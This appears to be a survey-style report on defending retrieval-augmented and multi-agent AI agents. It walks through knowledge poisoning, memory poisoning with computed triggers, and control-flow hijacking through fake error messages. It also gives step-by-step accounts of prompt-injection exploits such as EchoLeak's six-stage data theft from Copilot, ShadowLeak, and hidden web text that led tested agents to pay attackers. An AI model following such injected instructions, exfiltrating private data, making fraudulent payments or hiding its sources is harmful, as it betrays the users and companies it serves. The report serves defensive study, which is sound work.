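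None of the three defences tested worked consistently. On the same question set, marking retrieved text as data reduced the attack's success rate against Llama from 64% to 22%, while repeating the user's request after the retrieved text left it at 66%. A filter that removes suspicious passages cut the success rate against QwQ from 51% to 10%, but the rate against Qwen rose from 39% to 47%. Hiding the agent's reasoning and search queries from the attacker weakened the attack without stopping it. Across the three question sets, the success rate fell from 46–57% to 30–38% against QwQ, and from 23–53% to 23–33% against DeepSeek.

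A fixed-plan agent avoids this route if its plan also fixes the search queries. An invoice assistant that searches only for the names of approved suppliers would never look up an invented phrase. It would still be exposed to a single false record, and it would lose the benefit of further searches. A compromise would allow further searches but restrict their terms to approved names, though neither Korn nor Choi and colleagues tested this.

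The attack also requires the agent's search system to index several of the attacker's documents. This is difficult on the open web, where the documents compete with established sources and may face moderation, but easier in a company collection that many employees can edit.

### Independent sources

*LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes RobustRAG, a defence that uses voting to limit the influence of a false passage. The model answers from each retrieved passage separately, and the system combines the answers. If $r$ passages support the true answer and $p$ planted ones support the same false answer, a simple majority vote returns the true answer only when $r > p$. Passages that don't address the question don't affect the vote.

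Voting therefore works best for well-documented facts. A supplier's account number may appear in only one genuine record, in which case one false record ties the vote and two win it. According to the survey, existing defences are of limited use against adaptive attacks, and an attacker may be able to make every retrieved item false.

The sources also have to be independent. Two pages that the same employee can edit count as one source, even if they are worded differently. A record of past payments is better evidence, because someone who can edit the shared collection cannot change where the company sent last month's money.

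Whether such evidence exists depends on the claim. *Poisoned Playbooks* (2026), a study of agents that do security work, distinguishes three kinds of claim: those an agent can check against local files, those it can judge only from its own knowledge, and those it cannot refute. The assistant can compare an existing supplier's account number with past payments. If the supplier is new or has genuinely changed banks, there are no past payments to that account to check against. Someone at the company would have to confirm the number another way, such as by calling a contact whose details did not come from the email or the collection.

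### Who wrote the record

Controlling who can add or change documents in the collection stops the attack before retrieval begins. Little research has addressed this. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) found 42 papers on attacks that mainly target the collection, but only four on defences that mainly protect it or trace harmful answers back to it.

A company could use ordinary access rules to let only the accounts department edit bank details and to require a second person to approve each change. This would stop most employees from planting a false number, and it adds no model calls. An agent that searches the web has no such protection. Zou and colleagues cite an estimate that attackers could maliciously edit at least 6.5% of Wikipedia documents.

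Where outsiders must be able to contribute, the system can record where each passage came from and use that to rank search results. *Utility Under Attack* (2026) tests this on an agent's memory, where each entry has a trust level. It measures how much false material the system retrieves as well as how often the agent answers correctly. A correct answer alone doesn't show whether the ranking kept false entries out or the model read them and disregarded them.

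The software can also show provenance to the model, for example by labelling each passage with its author and date. The software must supply these labels, because a document can contain false credentials, as those in ToxicRAG do. An accurate label helps the model assess a passage, but does not guarantee that the model will rely on trusted passages over others.

A model may cite a source that did not determine its answer, so a citation is not reliable evidence of where the answer came from. *CiteShade* (2026) describes an attack in which a malicious document causes a wrong answer while the model cites a different, trusted source. The attack raised the rate of wrong answers from 1% to 68%. In tests that deleted sources to see which one affected the answer, the malicious document had the most influence in every case measured, and the cited source had none.

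Citations can also mislead without an attacker. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed facts in the retrieved passages and queried the model again to test whether its claims depended on those passages. Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims that could carry a citation came from the model's memory instead, and the model had then chosen citations that agreed with them.

An accountant who sees a payment request that cites the official supplier record should not assume that the account number came from that record. The payment software can avoid the problem by reading the number directly from the record, along with the name of the person who last changed it.

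## Hidden instructions and private data in retrieval

A retrieved document can give an agent false information, and it can also contain instructions. An agent that follows those instructions may fetch private records that the attacker can't access, then send the records out or act on them. The attacker only has to put text where the agent's search will find it.

### The lethal trifecta

In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) names three capabilities that together make this theft possible: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. The last is easy to overlook because an agent can pass data to an outsider just by requesting a web page, loading an image whose address contains the data, or showing the user a link to click. Sometimes one tool supplies all three. GitHub's MCP server let an agent open private repositories, read public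 issues that anyone can write, and publish what it found in the private repositories in a pull request (a proposed change to the code).

Willison lists 14 earlier cases in which researchers demonstrated such an attack on a real product, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to ChatGPT Operator in February 2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by blocking the route through which data could leave. These fixes did not make the models less likely to follow injected instructions. Willison is also suspicious of filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, because 95% is a failing grade in web security. A vendor can block these routes only in its own product, so users who combine tools from several suppliers have to avoid the trifecta themselves.

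### EchoLeak

EchoLeak, listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of software flaws, got past several defences in one attack. Its target was Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers employees' questions by searching their mailboxes, files and Teams chats. Only employees can use Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email. Aim Labs, the research group of the company Aim Security, showed that a single email could make Copilot send private data to an outside server. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, gives the researchers' own account, in which the attack crosses six boundaries:

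1. **Past the input filter.** Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers addressed their instructions to the employee and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let the email through.
2. **Into the prompt.** Copilot would read the email only if a search returned it. The researchers wrote one long email with sections on common workplace topics, such as onboarding and leave, and repeated the instructions in each. Different sections then matched different questions.
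3. **From the email to private data.** The instructions told the model to pick out the most sensitive information in its context, which included whatever Copilot had fetched to answer the employee.
4. **Into the answer.** Copilot removed ordinary links to outside sites from its answers, but missed a less common way of writing them. The stolen data formed part of the link's address, so clicking it would have sent the data to the attacker.
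5. **Out without a click.** The researchers had the model write an image instead of a link, because a browser fetches images automatically.
6. **Past the browser's restrictions.** Copilot's page could load images only from approved domains. One of these hosted a Teams service that would fetch another address on request, and it passed the data on to the attacker's server.

The email also told its recipient never to refer to it, so Copilot's answer did not name it as a source.

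Microsoft could repair the gaps in the filter, the link removal and the list of approved domains one by one. The third boundary had no check, because the email and the confidential files had both entered the prompt legitimately. Ravia calls this an "LLM scope violation" and considers it the core of the attack. Copilot is another confused deputy, because it read the files on behalf of the email's sender, who had no right to read them.

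*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) says that Aim Labs reported the problem in January 2025 and that Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public advisory of 11 June. According to the paper, Copilot now strips unusual links and embedded images from incoming external content, and Microsoft has added options to stop Copilot from using outside communications in certain contexts. The first change blocks the routes this attack used to send data out. The second addresses the third boundary, but may cause Copilot to miss a relevant email from a customer.

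Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). Microsoft knew of no attack on a customer, so EchoLeak showed that the theft was possible in a widely used product, but not that anyone had lost data. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known prompt injection to extract data from a production system, which is hard to reconcile with Willison's list. Ravia makes the narrower and more plausible claim that earlier attacks either needed the user to point the assistant at a malicious document or could extract only limited data, and that EchoLeak had neither limitation.

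Controls in the user's browser do not help when the agent makes its own web requests. In the ShadowLeak demonstration, an email with hidden instructions caused ChatGPT's Deep Research agent to search a Gmail inbox and visit a web address containing what it found. The request came from the service's own servers, so the user's browser and the employer's monitoring software would not necessarily record it. The researchers reported that the attack succeeded in every repeated test.

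Sub-agents can also send private data out. Willison describes a 2025 demonstration by the security company PromptArmor against Google's Antigravity coding tool. A web page with instructions in one-pixel type led the model to collect passwords and code from the user's workspace, then use a browser sub-agent to send them to a malicious site. A designer checking for the trifecta has to include the capabilities of every agent that the first one can call.

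### The Rule of Two

The trifecta fits the invoice assistant only partly. The assistant reads outsiders' emails, has private records, and could send data out in the reference field of a payment. But in the most damaging attack, an email supplies an account number and the assistant pays it. This attack needs no private data, so a designer who looked only for data leaks would miss it.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is broader. It lists three properties:

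- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

An agent should have at most two of these in a session. If it needs all three, it should not act without supervision, which means human approval or another reliable check. The invoice assistant has all three, so its designer has to restrict one:

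| Properties kept | What the designer restricts | Result for the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| B and C | Untrusted input | It reads only invoices from verified suppliers. New suppliers need another route, and a verified supplier's hacked mailbox is still dangerous. |
| A and C | Sensitive systems and data | It cannot see bank details or use the company's money, so it cannot do the job. |
| A and B | Changes and outside communication | It prepares payments, and separate software releases them only to accounts on file or after an accountant approves. |

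The last row is the practical choice. It resembles Meta's example of an email assistant that may send email only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The accounts on file must come from a record that only the accounts department can edit, not from the shared collection.

Meta allows an agent to exchange one property for another during a session. For example, an agent could browse the web first, then permanently give up outside communication before it opens internal systems. The invoice assistant can't do this, since it has to pay after reading the mail. It could instead read the mail in one session and pay in a second with a fresh context, but that helps only if little passes between them. A written summary of the emails might carry the attacker's instructions into the second session. A supplier number, an amount and a date, each in a fixed format, could not contain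 a command, though they could still be false.

Meta acknowledges that the rule has limits. It does not cover the agent's own mistakes or false statements in its answers, and a tired user may approve anything. The software also has to verify that a person gave the command. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent security*, reports a flaw that Manifold Security found in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The assistant started any of nine built-in tasks when the user clicked, but did not check that the click was genuine. Another browser extension could fake a click and make the assistant read the user's email, and in "Act without asking" mode the assistant did so silently.

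### Whose permissions the search uses

Private data can also leak through retrieval without an attacker. A company normally builds its search index in advance, using software that can read every document, although each employee is allowed to read only some of them. The search ranks passages by their similarity to the query, regardless of who is allowed to read them. If an assistant searches the whole index for everyone, a warehouse worker who asks about bonuses could get a passage from the managers' payroll file.

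Permission-aware retrieval prevents this by storing, with each passage, the users and groups who may read the original document. When a question arrives, ordinary software establishes who is asking, looks up that person's groups, and searches only what they may read. For a question $Q$ from user $u$, the system returns

$$\operatorname{TopK}_{T \in D_u} \, s(Q, T), \qquad D_u = \{\,T \in D : u \text{ may read } T\,\}$$

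where $D$ is the full collection and $s$ is the similarity score. The model plays no part in the decision, so no wording in a question or document can change it.

Removing forbidden passages before selecting the best matches keeps them from displacing passages the worker may read. Suppose the software instead takes the ten best matches from the whole collection and then removes the forbidden ones. If nine are forbidden, the worker gets a single passage, even if good ones that the worker may read ranked just below the top ten. The stored permissions can also be out of date. If the index copies them overnight, someone who loses access in the morning can still retrieve the document that afternoon. Checking permissions for each selected passage in the original document system prevents this but requires extra lookups.

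These checks also require the agent to search as the person it is working for. An agent that runs on a schedule under its own account isn't working for a specific person, so its account needs narrow permissions. Otherwise, it will have the same broad access as the indexing software.

Permission checks would not have stopped EchoLeak. As Reddy and Gujral describe it, Copilot read emails and files that the employee was entitled to read, so the search broke no rule. What was missing was a rule limiting where the answer could go once it combined an outsider's email with a confidential file. CaMeL's *Readers* tags enforce such a rule. Ordinary permissions still limit the loss, because an injection that hijacks the invoice assistant cannot extract payroll files the assistant cannot open.

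### What people have found on live websites

In April 2026, Google reported on a search for injected instructions in Common Crawl, a public archive that stores two to three billion web pages in each monthly snapshot. Most of the matches were harmless text, such as articles about prompt injection. Text addressed to agents can also be well meant. For example, Unit 42, the research group of Palo Alto Networks, opens its report on prompt injection by asking AI agents not to follow the examples it quotes. The real injections Google found were mostly pranks, advertising, and attempts to guide AI summaries or keep AI systems away. A few sought to steal data or delete files, but they looked like experiments by individual website owners. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not publish the underlying counts.

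Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses in the October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about eight in every million. Results from two services that scan internet-connected servers brought the total to 15,387 injections. More than half were meant to disrupt whatever read them, for example with requests for random numbers, and 1,521 were meant to promote a product, website or person. Only 13 were requests for secrets or a system's standing instructions.

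Khodayari and colleagues tested 100 of the injections by asking 13 models to summarise the pages containing them, with each page supplied in four formats. The models followed the injection in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. The rate was highest, at 3.9%, when software had reduced the page to plain text, probably because this removes the signs that the text was hidden. It was lowest, at 0.2%, when the models received the server's complete response. That figure overstates their resistance, since about a quarter of those runs produced no usable answer, mostly because the input was too long. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection but still followed it.

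The models in this test had no tools, so the test did not measure what an agent would do. The search looked for known phrases, such as commands to ignore previous instructions, so it would probably have missed EchoLeak's email, which read like a note to a colleague. A web archive also doesn't include mailboxes or company collections, where the invoice assistant gets its text. The low counts are therefore weak evidence about the risk from a careful attacker with a particular target.

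A later measurement also found few attacks. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) describes an October scan by the security company Signals Corps of HTTP headers, which servers send with web pages but browsers do not display. Among 217 million responses, the scan found 7,959 sites that sent headers aimed at AI agents, 30 of which attempted an injection. Khodayari and colleagues had found header injections on more than 1,600 hosts, but most of those came from the server-scanning services, so the lower count is not evidence of a decline.

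The clearest attempt at theft appears in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, a mid-2026 report by the security company Zscaler. Someone had built a website posing as the documentation for a software library and filled it with keywords to raise its search ranking. Text hidden from human visitors told AI agents that they needed a $3 licence key to fix an error, and directed them to a payment page. Zscaler built an agent with a web browser, a payment tool and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 models in a sandbox without real money. Four models paid: two versions of Meta's Llama 3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash. All four are older than today's leading models.

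Zscaler did not show that any agent outside its sandbox had paid. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but in larger amounts than the site requested, and Zscaler suspects that these payments came from earlier attacks. The site also asked human developers to pay, so even a payment of the requested amount would not have proved that an agent had made it. Yet an entry in the OECD's public AI incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), states that the campaigns caused financial losses. The monitor labels that summary as AI-generated, and Zscaler's report does not support the claim of losses.

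The lack of a confirmed victim is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. A company would have trouble noticing a leak like ShadowLeak, and a $3 payment is easy to miss. Amit Banker, Zscaler's director of security research, told SC Media that the attacker may have chosen such a small amount to stay within agents' usual spending limits.

### Memory that outlasts the session

Many agents save notes about past tasks in a memory. When a new task begins, they search this memory much as they search documents, and an attacker can poison it. Suppose an email fails to make the invoice assistant pay a false account but does make it save a note that the supplier has changed banks. The session ends, and an accountant deletes the email. The following month, the assistant searches its memory for that supplier and finds the note, which looks like something it established itself.

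*AgentPoison*, by Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), was an early demonstration. The researchers planted malicious examples in the memories or document collections of three agents, for driving, question answering and health records. They then computed a trigger, a short phrase that makes the encoder place any request containing it close to the planted examples and far from ordinary requests. When the trigger appeared, the agent retrieved the examples and tended to copy the harmful behaviour in them. The attack succeeded more than 80% of the time on average, with less than 0.1% of the stored material poisoned. Ordinary performance fell by less than 1%, so routine testing would be unlikely to reveal the attack.

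An attacker using this method must be able to write to the memory and get the trigger into a later request. The second is easy if the invoice assistant searches its memory using the text of each incoming email, because the attacker can send an email containing the trigger.

The other campaign in Zscaler's report could lead to a simpler kind of poisoning. A website impersonated DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings, and used hidden text to present itself to AI systems as the authoritative DeBank site. When Zscaler also supplied the genuine site, none of the 26 models accepted the fake. Without the genuine site, GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it was supplied alongside other web sources, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was supplied alone. Zscaler warns that such a mistake could contaminate what an agent retrieves later. An agent that saved the false address might send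 its user there weeks afterwards, though Zscaler did not test this.

Software can reduce the risk by recording what was in the prompt when the agent wrote each note. If the prompt included a stranger's email, the note would get the same low trust as the email, even if the agent wrote every word of the note. The record would also let an operator who discovers a malicious email find and delete every note it may have influenced. For the invoice assistant, the safest choice is to keep bank details out of memory and look them up in the accounts department's record for each payment.

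## Why an orchestrator believes its sub-agents' reports

An orchestrator often gets all its information about a task from its sub-agents' reports. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, part of the documentation for the coding agent Claude Code, recommends delegating work that would fill the main conversation with search results or logs. The sub-agent keeps that material in its own context and returns only a summary. This saves space in the orchestrator's context but leaves out the evidence behind the summary, including any details that might have shown that an email was malicious.

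### Three ways to choose the next sub-agent

In the simplest layout, ordinary software gives each sub-agent a turn in a fixed order, sometimes in a repeating cycle called round robin. In a second, a central orchestrator, which is a language model, reads the conversation so far and chooses which sub-agent runs next. In a third, the orchestrator also keeps a ledger, a set of notes on the task that it updates as it works.

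*Magentic-One* (Fourney, Bansal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft system of the third kind. Its orchestrator directs four sub-agents, one each to browse the web, read files, write code and run code. The last contains no language model and executes whatever code it receives.

The orchestrator keeps two ledgers. The task ledger holds known facts, facts to look up or work out, educated guesses, and a plan that assigns steps to sub-agents. The plan is only a hint, and nothing forces any agent to follow it. The progress ledger holds the answers to five questions that the orchestrator asks itself before every step:

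- Is the request complete?
- Is the team repeating itself?
- Is it making progress?
- Which agent should go next?
- What should that agent do?

A counter goes up whenever the team repeats itself or stops making progress. Once it passes two, the orchestrator considers what went wrong, updates the facts, rewrites the plan and makes every agent clear its context.

The three layouts give a false report different amounts of influence:

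| Layout | What selects the next sub-agent | What a false report can change |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Ordinary software | What later sub-agents do in their turns |
| Central orchestrator | A model that reads the conversation | The same, plus which sub-agent runs and with what instruction |
| Orchestrator with a ledger | A model that reads the conversation and its own notes | The same, plus the recorded facts and the plan |

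Giving sub-agents turns in a fixed order does not by itself make a system safe. If the sub-agent that runs code gets a turn in every cycle, a false report only has to be in the conversation at that point to reach it.

A ledger helps an orchestrator recover from honest mistakes, but if the orchestrator records a lie from a sub-agent's report as a verified fact, the lie remains after a reset clears the email or web page it came from. This risk follows from the system's design; Fourney and colleagues measured how many tasks the system completed, not how well it resisted attacks.

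### An error message that redirects the system

A sub-agent's report usually mixes data with coordination metadata. The data is what the task is about, such as a supplier's name or an invoice amount. The metadata describes the state of the work, such as whether a step succeeded, what error occurred and what should happen next. Conventional software keeps the two apart. For example, a web server sends its status code separately from the page, so a page containing the words "access denied" doesn't count as a failed request. But sub-agents typically report both in ordinary prose, and the orchestrator uses all of it to decide what to do.

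*Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code* (Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov, 2025) shows how an attacker can use a sub-agent's report to make an orchestrator run malicious code. The attacker writes a file or web page that looks like an error message, with instructions to run some code to see the contents. A sub-agent opens it and reports the apparent error. The orchestrator's job includes recovering from errors, so it passes the code to a sub-agent that can run it. The first sub-agent has followed only the orchestrator's instructions and accurately reported what it found. The attacker could use this technique, called control-flow hijacking, to run code on the user's device or copy private data out of the system.

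In a March 2025 study, Triedman and colleagues demonstrated the attack in several multi-agent frameworks that were new at the time. It succeeded even when the individual agents were not susceptible to direct prompt injection. The now-dated study is weak evidence of how often the attack would work on current models. The mechanism remains a concern because a model that has learned to ignore commands in documents may still try to fix a reported problem.

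In the invoice assistant, an attachment might look like a notice that the invoice will open only after the company makes a small payment to confirm its account. The mail sub-agent reports the problem, and the orchestrator asks the payment sub-agent to solve it. The request fits the task because the accountant asked for payments.

Some defences have a model check whether each call to a sub-agent is related to the user's goal and likely to further it. In *Breaking and Fixing Defenses Against Control Flow Hijacking in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) got past such checks, even when advanced models performed them, because fixing an error does seem to further the goal. The chained steps that Patlan and colleagues added to a stored plan similarly seemed relevant to the user's request. Jha and colleagues propose a defence called ControlValve, which instead applies control-flow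 integrity to calls between agents.

Software can also report some of the metadata itself. When a usage limit or server error ends a sub-agent's run, Claude Code now reports the failure to the orchestrator instead of returning the error text as the sub-agent's findings. This covers only failures that Claude Code detects, not an error message that a sub-agent found in a file.

Claude Code also scans each sub-agent's final report before the orchestrator reads it. The scan puts a backslash into text that imitates Claude Code's own messages, so the orchestrator reads it as ordinary text. It adds a warning line to reports that imitate certain system tags or mention settings that bypass permission checks. Anthropic says the scan does not judge whether content is malicious or replace limits on what a sub-agent can reach. A false error in plain English would probably pass through unmarked.

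### The weaker reader

An attacker may not need to redirect the system. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted false records, a form of knowledge poisoning, to test whether an orchestrator would accept a sub-agent's report of a record that it would reject if it read the record itself.

The November study used 180 short fictional passages, each with a question that had two possible answers, such as which of two people designed a treaty. The system had to find the answer in a store of files. One genuine record supported the correct answer, and one or more forgeries supported the other. Most forgeries had two warning signs: they predated the record they supposedly corrected, and they lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had. The researchers counted a failure when the system answered correctly without the forgery but gave the attacker's answer with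 it.

In Claude Code, the orchestrator was Claude Opus 5 and the weaker sub-agent was Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, they were GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra. The table gives the number of failures out of 180. A dash marks a combination the researchers did not run.

| Product and forgery | Orchestrator alone | Weaker model alone | Orchestrator with weaker sub-agent | Orchestrator with equal sub-agent |
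|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, combined forgeries | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 | – |
| Claude Code, correction without warning signs | 175 | – | 173 | – |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |
| Codex, combined forgeries | 99 | – | 122 | – |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 | – |
| Codex, correction without warning signs | 180 | – | 180 | – |
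| Codex, repetition by later sources | 0 | – | 0 | – |

The archivist's note claimed that someone had misread the original record. The combined attack used five documents: a correction, a note and three sources repeating the false answer.

Opus 5 accepted the combined forgeries once in 180 runs when it read the files itself, 75 times when it relied on Haiku, and never when it relied on a second copy of Opus 5. Delegation alone therefore did not cause the failures. It also caused none in either product when the store contained no forgeries.

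Wang and Mannby state that strong orchestrators almost never failed when working alone in over 1,000 trials, but this holds only for some types of forgery. GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the forged correction notice in 172 of 180 runs without any sub-agent, and both orchestrators accepted nearly every correction that had no warning signs. A weaker reader adds the most risk when a forgery contains mistakes that a careful reader would notice. An attacker who copies the catalogue line and gets the date right can fool the strong model directly.

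The claim in the paper's title also needs qualification. With the archivist's note, the Claude Code system failed about as often as Haiku alone, 20 times against 22. With the combined forgeries, it failed 75 times against Haiku's 136, so the orchestrator prevented some errors. The system and Haiku alone also failed on mostly different questions. Of the 22 questions that Haiku alone got wrong with the archivist's note, the system got only five wrong. Some of this difference is random variation, because repeated measurements of the same question disagreed 13% of the time. An operator could not reliably find the vulnerable questions by testing the sub-agent once.

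The researchers repeated the comparison in their own small test program, using false answers that several later sources repeated. Three strong orchestrators made no errors in 540 runs working alone, 11 errors in 540 with equally strong sub-agents, and 553 errors in 900 with weaker ones. The 900 runs cover five pairings, from GPT-5.5 with GPT-5-nano, which failed 92 times in 180, to Opus 4.6 with gpt-oss-20b, which failed 148 times. Two of the other sub-agent models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o-mini, are years out of date, so the pooled error rate overstates the risk with a sensible modern pairing.

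The effect appeared in an issue tracker, a lab notebook and a policy archive. Across the three, the combined forgeries succeeded in none of 59 direct runs but in 32 of 60 delegated ones.

### What the summary leaves out

Claude Code makes sub-agents' reports available, so Wang and Mannby could check what the orchestrator had received. When Opus 5 read the combined forgeries itself, it noted their missing provenance in all 180 runs, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96 of 180.

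The orchestrator failed in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left out the problem (64%), and in 21 of the 96 where the report included it (22%). This suggests that leaving it out mattered, but the researchers did not control which reports mentioned the problem, and Haiku may have omitted it most often on questions that were harder for other reasons. With the archivist's note, only 55 reports mentioned the problem. The orchestrator failed in 4 of those runs and in 16 of the other 125, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

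Missing detail can't explain everything, since the 22% failure rate with the warning is still far above Opus 5's single failure in 180 when it read the files itself. An orchestrator may also check less after it delegates. Opus 5 averaged 6.3 turns with tool calls when it searched the files itself and 3.2 when it used Haiku. Wang and Mannby present reduced checking as a hypothesis because they did not test the effect of forcing or preventing a check while keeping the delegation the same.

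Orchestrators also accepted false reports more often from sub-agents than from peer agents. They accepted the same text in 102 of 120 runs (85%) when it arrived as a sub-agent's result and in 18 of 39 (46%) when it arrived as a message from a peer. Models may treat the result of a task they assigned as more reliable than another agent's opinion, although 46% is still not a safe rate.

In a further simulation, an aggregator, the model that writes the final answer, received a report from a worker that an attacker had misled. Five aggregators repeated the worker's error in 751 of 757 runs. This is less surprising given that the fact was fictional and the aggregators had no other evidence about it. When they also received the original record, they made no errors in 780 runs, even though the workers were still wrong.

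A single model can lose information in the same way when it writes a summary for itself. For *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) created 100 sets of web pages, each repeating a claim about something fictional that came from one weak source, such as an anonymous guess on a forum. When asked directly, GPT-4o recognised the weak source in 97 of the 100 sets. But when it answered from a briefing it had written earlier, 76 of its 100 answers presented the claim as established. Attaching GPT-4o's own verdict on the source reduced this number to three.

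GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never made this mistake when they could see the pages. Jiao and colleagues tested the handover itself only with four OpenAI models, none newer than GPT-4.1. Their result still shows that a sub-agent can notice that a source is poor and leave that out of its report, a weakness that a more capable reader does not remove.

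### How realistic the test was

Wang and Mannby did not alter Claude Code or Codex, but they forced the orchestrators to delegate. They removed the orchestrator's file tools in Claude Code and told the orchestrator in Codex to use a sub-agent. An orchestrator that still had its file tools could have opened the suspicious record itself.

The paper describes a cheaper sub-agent as each product's default, but the companies' documentation does not support this. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's built-in search sub-agent used to run on Haiku but now inherits the main conversation's model, up to Opus. User-defined sub-agents also inherit that model unless someone chooses another. OpenAI says Codex starts sub-agents only when the user explicitly asks. Pairing a strong orchestrator with a weak reader is therefore a choice, though an attractive one, since Anthropic recommends cheaper models such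 as Haiku to control costs.

The questions also allowed only two answers, whereas a real system could report that two records conflict and ask a person to decide, as Korn's on-demand retrieval agent did on some questions.

The attack did not transfer to a code repository, where an agent can verify a claim with one quick search. Explicit instructions to the reader also failed wherever the researchers tested them. The danger they demonstrated is a believable false record that takes effort to check. A false account number for a supplier in a shared collection fits that description closely.

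### Keeping the evidence with the claim

Wang and Mannby tested three defences against an attack that succeeded in 15 of 40 runs. The attack succeeded in 3 of 40 runs with a verifier that required the sub-agent to quote the original record, in 1 of 40 with a verifier that was only warned that the store might be unreliable, and in none of 40 when the orchestrator was told to read the record itself. With so few runs, the differences between the defences could be due to chance, and no successful attacks in 40 runs is compatible with a true success rate of about 9%.

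The warning is the easiest of the three to add but the hardest to rely on. The forgeries contained deliberate mistakes that a suspicious reader could find, and nobody revised them after seeing the defence. The test also did not measure how often a verifier given the warning rejects genuine records. If false alarms were frequent in the invoice assistant, accountants would learn to ignore its alarms.

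Reading the record directly is more dependable than relying on a sub-agent's summary, but an orchestrator that rereads everything gains little from delegating. It could reread only the facts that determine an action. For example, a mail sub-agent would summarise the week's correspondence, while the orchestrator or the payment software would look up each account number. This protects against a poor summary, but not against a false record that would mislead a stronger model too.

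When an orchestrator has to rely on a report, a separate label can preserve information about the source. In Jiao and colleagues' test, when Claude Opus 4.8 labelled the sources, four cheaper models accepted all 384 well-supported claims and none of the 400 weak ones. With instructions to mention the source in an ordinary written briefing instead, the models again accepted no weak claims, but they accepted only 344 of the well-supported ones. A fixed English sentence worked as well as a structured data field, so the format mattered less than preventing later models from rewriting the label.

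A label's reliability depends on the model or software that produces it. When a deliberately poor model did the labelling, the cheaper models accepted 159 of the 164 claims it labelled wrongly and none of the 236 it labelled correctly. Jiao and colleagues did not test attacks on the labelling model. For the invoice assistant, ordinary software could attach to each report a list of the emails and documents the sub-agent opened, much as it can for notes in memory.

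Asking a second sub-agent helps only if it uses different evidence. In another test, Jiao and colleagues changed only the citations on a set of pages, so that the pages relied on either one source or two independent ones. GPT-5.5 accepted 4 of 100 claims when the pages shared one source and 93 of 100 when they had two. GPT-4o accepted all 100 in both cases. Of the 12 models tested, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Claude Opus 4.8 clearly distinguished between the two cases. Many orchestrators might therefore treat two sub-agents' reports as confirming each other even when both sub-agents read the same forged bank record.

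### Trust in a sub-agent's name

An orchestrator may also judge a report by who appears to have written it. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with TrustFork, a benchmark of 1,890 tasks. Each task had an orchestrator and four sub-agents. Three worked for the user, and the fourth had a private goal that could cause harm, such as ignoring a risk or following an injected instruction. The tests covered 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three agent frameworks, and varied the sub-agent names and model families shown to the orchestrator.

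When one sub-agent gave a risky response and another contradicted it, the orchestrator still adopted or carried out the risky response in 72.0% of cases, averaged across the 16 systems. The rate ranged from 48% to 100%, but it did not reliably predict actual damage. In the OpenCode framework, the two systems with the highest rates, which used Kimi K3 and Kimi K2.6, had the lowest scores for harm at the end of the task. A language model did the scoring and agreed reasonably well with experts on a sample of 96 runs.

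Labels strongly affected which sub-agents the orchestrator consulted. It obtained the risky response in 25.9% of tasks when labels truthfully showed which sub-agents belonged to its own model family, and in 74.6% when the labels were reversed. The share of tasks in which the risky response determined the final action rose less, from 18.1% to 25.3%.

The labels may not have caused all of these changes. In the examples Mao and colleagues describe in detail, the group of models behind the labels changed along with the label. If that was also true of the wider comparison, some of the difference could come from the models.

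Consulting more sub-agents helped only partly. When the orchestrator could choose how many to consult, it adopted an unsafe recommendation in 63.8% of the tasks where one was available. Requiring it to consult all four reduced this to 33.5%, but the risk spread to later work only five percentage points less often. The timing of corrections mattered more. When all four had replied and the evidence conflicted, risk spread in 13.4% of tasks if the orchestrator corrected course before the first action, and in 56.5% if it did so afterwards. A payment system, for example, should therefore settle disagreements before it sends money.

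In tests with one orchestrator model, MiniMax-M3, verified identity labels increased final harm in all three frameworks, probably because they made a risky sub-agent look more credible. Hiding the labels improved 20 of 24 measurements, but final harm still rose slightly in two of the three frameworks. As with signed Agent Cards, proof of identity can stop an impostor but does not show that a genuine sub-agent's report is true.

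Reusing an agent's name can also send a message to the wrong agent. Claude Code checks for this and refuses to send the message if the name now belongs to a newer agent than the one it reached earlier in the conversation. The check doesn't stop an orchestrator from wrongly trusting a report from the right agent.

### Where the attack enters a pipeline

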